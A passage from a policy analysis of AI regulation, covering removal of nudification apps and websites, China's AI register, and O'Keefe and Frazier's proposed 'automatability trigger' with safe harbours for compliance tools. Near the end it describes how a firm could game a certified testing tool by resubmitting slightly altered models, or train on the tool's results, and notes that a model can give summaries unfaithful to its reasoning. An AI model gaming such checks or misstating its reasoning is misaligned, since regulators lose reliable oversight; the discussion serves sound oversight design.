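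Keeping a list of such sites would cost little. ISD's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 sites, 163 of them reachable from the UK. If an official spent half an hour a week on each site, the work would take about 4,700 hours a year, or just under three staff-years. The authority could send the confirmed addresses to every intermediary at the same time. Most of the remaining cost would come from dealing with companies that did not act and sites that returned.

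### Two reviews of the app stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in one of Apple's and Google's stores and 47 in the other, with some apps in both. It tested them using AI-generated pictures of women. Both companies' rules already prohibited such apps. Google's rules ban even apps that claim to undress people as a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

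Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that the apps had been downloaded more than 700 million times and had earned over $117 million. These figures overstate the trade in fake nudes because many of the apps were general image or video tools, and the totals include all uses of them. The stores still had a financial interest in the apps, since they take up to 30% of in-app purchases, according to Android Authority, which would be at most about $35 million here.

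AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports that Apple removed 28 apps after the project and the broadcaster CNBC contacted it. CNBC reported that the project checked and found only 24 gone. It also reported that Apple had restored two apps after their developers submitted corrected versions, which may explain part of the difference.

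In April the project looked at how users find such apps. According to Campaign for Accountability, the stores were still approving some of these apps and sometimes directing users to them through search and advertising. *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of the top results for searches on the subject could create altered images of women. Some of the apps appeared in paid placements. A company that sells advertising against a search term can also screen the results for that term, so the stores could have addressed at least this part of the problem without new detection technology.

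*Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as 'Nudify' Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the apps in the April review had 483 million downloads. The fall from 700 million doesn't show success, because the two figures are running totals for different sets of apps. ISD's store searches are better evidence of improvement. By June 2026, they no longer returned apps that the same terms had previously brought up.

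The published checks do not appear to track individual developers, so the share of removed apps that came back is unknown. Apple and Google already hold records of each removed app's developer, payment account and code, and could measure this share by reporting how many later submissions matched. An outside researcher who finds a similar app under a new name can usually only guess that the same people made it.

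### Traffic to the websites

Websites don't need a store's approval, and their audience appears to have grown, based on the available figures. Ten of the top sites that Indicator tracked received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. A year later, the ten most-visited sites received more than 38 million visits.

The increase is probably smaller than it looks. The two lists may contain different sites, and the figures are a traffic company's estimates. A visit also does not mean someone made an image. Even so, the trend shows no sign that two years of lawsuits, press exposure and removals had shrunk the market. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google in December 2026, well over a year after Indicator first counted them.

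Traces of a site can remain online after it is removed. Shultz and colleagues found search records connected with 26 members of the European Parliament from removed domains, including some that authorities had seized. They recommend that search engines drop every result for a domain once authorities seize it. This rule is easy to automate because the seizure has already settled whether the site is illegal.

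### China's register and removal campaigns

In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must file it with the country's Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. The agency publishes the names of approved services, of which there were 346 by the end of March 2025 and about 750 by the end of that year. Smaller firms that build on an approved model through its API complete a simpler local registration. App stores must check an AI app's paperwork before listing it.

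In April 2025 the administration began a three-month campaign against misuse of AI, including unregistered services and tools that undress people in photographs. In June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and AI agents. It also reported that platforms had removed about 960,000 items of content and acted against 3,700 accounts. In February 2026 it reported action against another 13,421 accounts and more than 543,000 items, mainly over AI content without the required labels.

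The total of 3,500 is about ten times the number of services on the national list that March. It shows how quickly a government can get products removed when it can order platforms to act, but not how many of those products made fake nudes. The administration did not say how many were harmful tools and how many were services that only lacked a registration. Like the FCA's count of takedowns, the total also does not show how many products returned.

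Checking whether an app is registered is easy to automate and should rarely produce errors, but the result is a much weaker guide to whether the app is harmful. In August 2023 Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before new rules took effect there, telling developers that they needed a permit. Some of those apps may have been safe. A European register would have the opposite problem of missing harmful services, because the anonymous operators of nudification sites would not sign up. App stores could still require registration from every image generator they list, but lawful developers would bear nearly all the cost.

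### Lawful editors and broad filters

The same technology has many lawful uses. The EU's ban allows virtual clothes fitting, medical simulations, nude art that does not realistically depict an identifiable person, and intimate images made with the subject's explicit consent. It also allows brightening an existing intimate picture if this does not expose more of the body. An automated filter that looks for nudity, or for words such as "body" and "clothes" in an app's description, cannot reliably distinguish these uses from abuse.

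Suppose a store lists 20,000 lawful image editors and 200 apps that break the ban. Its filter catches 90% of the illegal apps and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 180 illegal apps and 400 lawful ones, a precision of 31%. Removing all 580 at once would take down more than twice as many lawful apps as illegal ones. A person could test each flagged app for half an hour in a total of 290 hours, so a large store has little excuse for skipping this step.

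Many flagged apps will fall between the two groups. A general editor may produce fake nudes because its maker never added a safeguard, and correcting this would protect people while keeping a lawful product available. The two apps that Apple restored are examples, assuming the corrections worked. Giving a week's notice to a service whose only purpose is to undress people would mostly give it another week to harm them.

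Developers in the EU have better appeal rights against an app store than against a model provider. The Digital Services Act requires large app stores to give reasons for a removal and to offer a complaint procedure. Web hosts must also give reasons, but those that do not run a platform need not offer the same appeal. The Act gives developers no comparable appeal against companies that withdraw payment or sign-in services.

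As with Anthropic's account bans, published appeal figures are weak evidence of how many removals were mistakes. In 2022, Apple removed 186,195 apps from its store for all kinds of reasons, received 18,412 appeals and restored 616 apps, or 3% of appeals and 0.3% of removals.

Payment companies can cause especially broad removals because they deal with a whole shop rather than each product. In July 2025 the games marketplace itch.io hid all its adult games from search and browsing, including lawful ones, after payment companies raised concerns about some of them. Shultz and colleagues want payment providers, hosts, app stores and domain registrars to have legal duties to check their customers. Lawful firms would be safer if the law also limited these duties to services that an authority had confirmed as illegal, or required a hearing soon after each cutoff.

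### Displacement

Removal reduces harm only if some users give up instead of going elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on this, although it covers the sharing of images rather than the apps that make them. In May 2025, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites closed after a service provider withdrew its support. The Take It Down Act became law the same month.

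The researchers followed three forums that had separate sections for deepfakes and for other pornography. They compared the deepfake section with a synthetic control, a combination of other sections that had followed the same trend before the events. The estimated effect is the gap between the two afterwards. Sharing of deepfakes and requests for them rose on the forums, and some forums gained new contributors.

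So at least some of the activity moved. The law and the closure came too close together for the study to separate their effects. Total activity could still have fallen, because the three forums may have gained less than the closed site lost.

ISD found that some people use nudification apps to control or publicly humiliate a particular woman. If an app is removed, they may keep looking until they find another tool. A teenager who sees an app in a store's search suggestions and tries it on a classmate may never have looked for a website. Removing apps from stores and advertisements is likely to prevent more of this second kind of abuse, because it removes the suggestion to use an app as well as the app itself.

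Users with some technical skill can run an open model on their own computers without involving an app store or payment company. AI Forensics audited tools on the host of open models and found moderation on only 3% of them. Stricter checks by the host would affect people who use the tools online, but not copies that people had already downloaded.

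## A proposal to start regulation only when compliance can be automated

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose an "automatability trigger", under which some AI laws would take effect once software can do most of the compliance work cheaply and accurately. The EU's ban on nudification apps, by contrast, took effect on a date lawmakers fixed in advance. The two legal scholars usually disagree about how soon to regulate AI. Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* presents their trigger as a bargain in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents agree now to a law that will bind firms later.

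### Automated compliance

Automated compliance lowers the firm's compliance costs, whereas most of the automation in the earlier cases lowers the overseer's monitoring costs. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to run safety tests on other AI systems, compile transparency reports, watch for security incidents and report them. AI could also follow changes in the law, train staff and write to the regulator.

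Small firms have the most to gain from this proposal. In *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), an interview about the proposal, Frazier said that updating a privacy policy may cost a start-up about $5,000 in legal fees, and that a typical start-up spends around $55,000 a month. Lawmakers often protect small firms by exempting them, for example with compute thresholds, but this leaves their products unregulated. Frazier gave the example of AI companions, which need little computing power but can harm young users.

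The law professor Paul Ohm goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), arguing that compliance costs will fall so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He reviews the AI Act's requirements for technical documentation, data summaries, instructions and staff training, and concludes that AI can partly or entirely automate each one.

Ohm also cites a German copyright case about a data set that listed the addresses of billions of online images. Copyright owners can opt out of some data mining if they do so in a "machine readable" way. A Hamburg court accepted opt-outs in ordinary terms of service, because language models can now read them. No company could have paid staff to read the terms that apply to billions of images.

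Ohm counts only paperwork and similar office work as compliance burden, so his claim is narrower than it sounds. If the CV-screening company's software rejects too many women, AI might write the bias report for a few euros, but Ohm's definition excludes the cost of fixing the software. He also accepts that AI cannot fully automate compliance with rules that require people to meet, such as a review by the company's board, and that compliance with badly drafted rules will be hard to automate.

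O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does. AI agents cannot guard a data centre, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release. Firms also bear an opportunity cost, which is what they could have earned by using the same money and staff elsewhere. Even if costs eventually approach zero, lawmakers still have to decide what to do until then.

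Recent evidence suggests that human work will remain the main expense for some time. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a software-assisted audit of a chatbot that took 18 hours and reproduced every finding of a 72-hour manual audit. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged, so even if the software had taken no time, 19% of the original hours would have remained. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) models nuclear licensing with AI on both sides and estimates $400 of computing and $27,000 of remaining labour for the most novel category of questions.

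Making compliance work cheaper can also create more of it. An essay on the site AI as Normal Technology warns that AI may make legal work more abundant while legal outcomes stay expensive, partly because each side responds to the other. A regulator that can read longer files may start asking for them. Ohm sees a related danger that lawmakers will write rules too complex for people to understand.

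### The illustrative trigger

O'Keefe and Frazier attach their trigger to a hypothetical bill on biological weapons, which would fine anyone who exported a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without authorisation. The bill would cover only models that were trained with more than $10 million of computing power and could help a person without advanced training in synthetic biology engineer a pathogen. Compared with having only the internet, the model would have to raise that person's chance of success by 50% or halve the cost.

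Human experts do most of this testing today, which a large firm can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system existed that:

- can tell whether the law covers a model;
- has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of no more than 1% each;
- is available to all regulated firms on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, for no more than $10,000 per model;
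- produces an easily understood summary for further human review.

The numbers are placeholders that lawmakers could change. One advantage of the trigger is that it depends on an actual price instead of a forecast. The European Commission first estimated that the AI Act would cost a company at most €10,000, and later said several of its cost estimates could be too low (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

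For a firm that has spent $10 million on training, a $10,000 test adds 0.1% to that cost. The same price could be prohibitive under a law without that minimum. The CV-screening company could fine-tune an open-weight model for less than $7. If it updated the model every month and had to test each version, it would pay $120,000 a year for testing on a turnover of €2 million. A law aimed at small firms would need a much lower price limit or a limit on the yearly total.

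### Ten covered models among 10,000

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 models, that the law covers 10 of them, and that a tool only just meets both error limits. On average, the tool finds 9.9 of the covered models and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Only about 9% of the models it flags are therefore covered by the law. Testing every model at the maximum price would cost $100 million, or about $10 million for each covered model found.

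A real statute would have to define "false positive rate." Some people use the term to mean the share of flags that are wrong. Under that definition, the limit would let the tool wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 of the models that the law does not cover.

Screening before the test would solve much of the problem. The sample bill already excludes models trained with $10 million of computing power or less, and a firm's bills can show this before anyone runs the tool. The screen cannot lose a covered model, because cheaper models are outside the law. The results depend on how many models pass it:

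| Models tested | Cost of testing | Covered models found | Models wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no screen) | $100 million | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 200 | $2 million | 9.9 | 1.9 | 84% |

A dangerous model trained for $9 million would be exempt from the law. Like a compute threshold, the $10 million minimum would have to fall over time. The tool would then check more models that are harmless, and its precision would drop again.

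Firms also need a way to contest a flag. The trigger requires a summary that people can review, but it does not specify who pays for the review or whether the firm may release its model in the meantime. In the interview, O'Keefe contrasted a $1 million evaluation with a $10,000 one, stressing that he had made up the numbers. If a human evaluation did cost $1 million, the trigger's price limit would leave out most of the expense. Reviewing the 110 flags in the first row would cost $110 million, more than running the tool on all 10,000 models. Even with 12 flags, review would cost $12 million and the tool only $2 million.

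A firm could also exploit the tool's misses by making small changes to a covered model and testing each version. If the tool's errors are independent, 100 attempts would cost $1 million and give the firm a 63% chance of at least one pass. O'Keefe and Frazier mention a worse possibility, in which someone uses the tool's results as a training signal to build a model that is better at engineering pathogens. The authority would therefore need to know who was using the tool and how often, and to be suspicious of a pass that follows many failures.

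### Certifying the error rates

Before the law can start, the Secretary has to establish that the tool meets the limits. The false positive rate is fairly easy to measure because there are thousands of harmless models to test, but the false negative rate is much harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of covered models, an evaluator would need to test it on about 300 of them without any misses, and in the example only 10 exist. The evaluator could train more for the purpose, but the tool might recognise these more easily than real ones, and building them would itself be dangerous.

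Someone also has to determine which models are covered. Suppose 10% of untrained people complete a harmless substitute task using the internet and 15% complete it with a model's help, an increase of 50%. A trial would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The bill would also have to specify that "50%" means a relative increase, such as from 10% to 15%, because a reader could take it to mean a rise from 10% to 60%.

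Tools for the AI Act have a different problem, because the correct answer is often a matter of legal judgement. Even the legal experts in the earlier test of AI graders often disagreed, and a 1% error limit is of little use without an agreed answer to measure errors against.

The available tools are also much less accurate than that. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for gaps in firms' compliance with the AI Act. On nine AI systems, it had an F1 score of 0.831 for identifying types of gap. F1 combines the share of reported gaps that are real with the share of real gaps found, and a perfect score is 1. If the two shares were equal, the software would miss about 17% of the gaps.

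Simpler tools are already popular. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 publicly available checkers, including one from the European Commission. One of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The researchers described six imaginary systems, one of them for screening CVs, to eight questionnaire-based checkers and studied the resulting 48 reports. Many reports did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, although the two roles have very different legal duties. Tao and colleagues concluded that the checkers are useful only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance.

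### The cost of waiting

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that AI may become dangerous before compliance can be automated. They argue that a system too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk than one that can, at least where the risk grows with general ability. This is plausible for engineering pathogens, though a model could become good at biology before anyone had built and certified a reliable test. The argument does not hold for narrower harms such as nudification apps, which need only a modest image model. Waiting for advanced compliance software would not have protected the victims of those apps.

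Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed them, objected that a trigger favours delay. He pointed out that regulators have often set limits on car emissions before the technology to meet them existed, giving manufacturers a deadline to develop it. Frazier replied that lawmakers could add a backstop, so that the law would take effect after 18 months or three years even if no compliance tool existed by then.

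A backstop would also address a weakness that the two admit in their Lawfare article. The sample text does not require the Secretary to make a determination, so an administration opposed to regulation could put it off indefinitely. O'Keefe suggested that firms might challenge a determination in court, but it would be harder to challenge the Secretary's failure to make one.

The EU considered a similar mechanism. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the AI Act's high-risk rules after it confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were available. Niestadt reports that the rules would have applied six months after that confirmation for uses such as hiring, and 12 months after it for regulated products. The proposal set no limits on price or accuracy, but it included a backstop date for each group.

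SME United, which represents small European firms, wanted the start date of the AI Act's high-risk rules tied to standards and guidance, while the technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that firms faced a "moving target" because the Commission could trigger the countdown early. The law the EU adopted in July 2026 turned the two backstop dates into fixed start dates. The American trigger would be harder to plan for because it would give firms only one month's notice.

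Another objection is that AI companies have little reason to build a tool that would bring a law they oppose into force. O'Keefe replied that other firms could build it on top of an existing model, including an open-weight one, and that antitrust law would probably stop AI companies from agreeing to withhold it. But until the law takes effect, nobody has to buy the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments could promise in advance to buy one that works, or pay for the data needed to develop it.

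In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock respond to the same timing problem by calling for radical efforts to keep options open before transformative AI arrives. The two approaches are compatible, because a government waiting for a trigger could use the time to hire staff and collect the test cases it would need to certify a tool.

### Safe harbours for approved tools

If a regulator can identify a reliable tool, it could also offer a safe harbour to firms that use it. O'Keefe and Frazier describe several forms of this protection. Inspectors might visit such firms less often, or a court might presume that a firm complied unless the regulator proved otherwise. In the strongest version, proper use of the tool would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits. A firm that manipulated the tool or gave it misleading information would lose the protection.

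For a small firm, a safe harbour could be worth more than the savings on paperwork, because the firm would know in advance what it had to do to comply. A safe harbour also increases the temptation to satisfy the tool and ignore the law's purpose. Rozenshtein raised this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Frazier answered that the tool would only take over existing paperwork and would not necessarily bring a reward, so firms would have little reason to change their behaviour. That answer does not work for a tool that comes with a safe harbour, because the safe harbour is a reward.

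Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, show with a mathematical model how this can happen. An AI vendor has to meet a visible requirement, such as providing documentation, to make a sale. It meets that requirement exactly, and spends money on reducing harm only as far as the expected penalties justify. In their worked example, harm has a 60% probability if the vendor takes no precautions:

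| Conditions | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Customers cannot easily switch vendor, and there are no independent audits | 37% |
| Customers can switch more easily | 27% |
| Customers can switch more easily, and there are independent audits | 0% |

The percentages depend on Burnat and Davidson's illustrative values, but the model is useful for comparing the safe harbours. Liability for actual harm gives the vendor a reason to take precautions even when nobody can verify them. A safe harbour that ruled out negligence suits would remove much of that incentive, while a presumption that the authority or a victim could rebut would preserve more of it. Less frequent inspections would also be risky unless the authority kept some random checks.

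The companies that sell compliance tools need supervision too. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance, of fabricating evidence for security certificates and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. The allegations are unproven. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that the customers may be liable if their certificates are flawed. Delve had claimed more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. If an approved tool turned out to be fraudulent, a regulator would have to decide whether the firms that had relied on it in good faith kept their protection.

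A single approved vendor could also charge too much. The sample trigger limits the price when the law starts but has no rule for later increases, or for newer models on which the tool fails. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest offering a safe harbour only when several vendors qualify. Competition should lower prices, but firms would have a reason to choose the most lenient tool. The authority could discourage this by re-examining a random sample of the models each tool had cleared.

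### Delegating the regulator's decisions

O'Keefe and Frazier also want regulators to automate some of their own work. A firm's AI could query the regulator's AI about how a rule applied and receive an answer in seconds. The regulator could design its system so that officials read the firm's confidential documents only if a dispute arose. AI could also draft many versions of a proposed rule, and firms' systems could estimate how much each version would cost their firms.

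The CV-screening company might use such a service to ask whether a new feature made its product high-risk. In the interview, O'Keefe imagined that a firm could later defend itself by showing that the regulator's AI had approved its plans. This defence would make the answer valuable but also bind the authority to the system's mistakes, perhaps for hundreds of firms that had asked the same question. If firms could not rely on the answer, they would still have to pay a lawyer. The authority could compromise by making answers binding only for routine questions and having an official confirm the rest.

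Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the way American law controls government agencies. Congress gives agencies power because they know more about their fields than legislators do, although they may pursue aims of their own. AI systems present a similar problem. Caputo takes several conditions from this comparison:

- The delegation should have a specific, limited purpose, and people may need to keep the most important decisions.
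- The system should give the true reasons for its decisions, which are not always the same as a plausible explanation written afterwards.
- People affected should have a chance to contribute, and the system should have to respond to what they say.
- An accountable person may need to approve the result.

The sample trigger meets the first and last conditions fairly well. The legislature sets the error limits and the price, and the Secretary decides whether a tool meets them. The trigger does less to ensure that the reasons a tool gives are true. A language model can write a clear summary that does not reflect how it reached its result, so an evaluator would also need to check the summaries against the underlying tests. The sample text also does not provide for public comment, although outside biologists might notice flaws in the tool that the Secretary's staff missed.

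American courts might require some of this anyway. They must be able to trace a rational connection between the evidence, an agency's reasoning and its rule, according to an article on the legal blog Notice & Comment, which discusses whether an agency that relies on AI can provide one. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which government must become more sophisticated to keep up with technology, but in doing so becomes harder for courts and Congress to understand. A Secretary who used one AI system to certify another would risk falling into this trap. Publishing the test results would help, as long as the authority withheld details that someone could use to build a weapon or cheat the tool.
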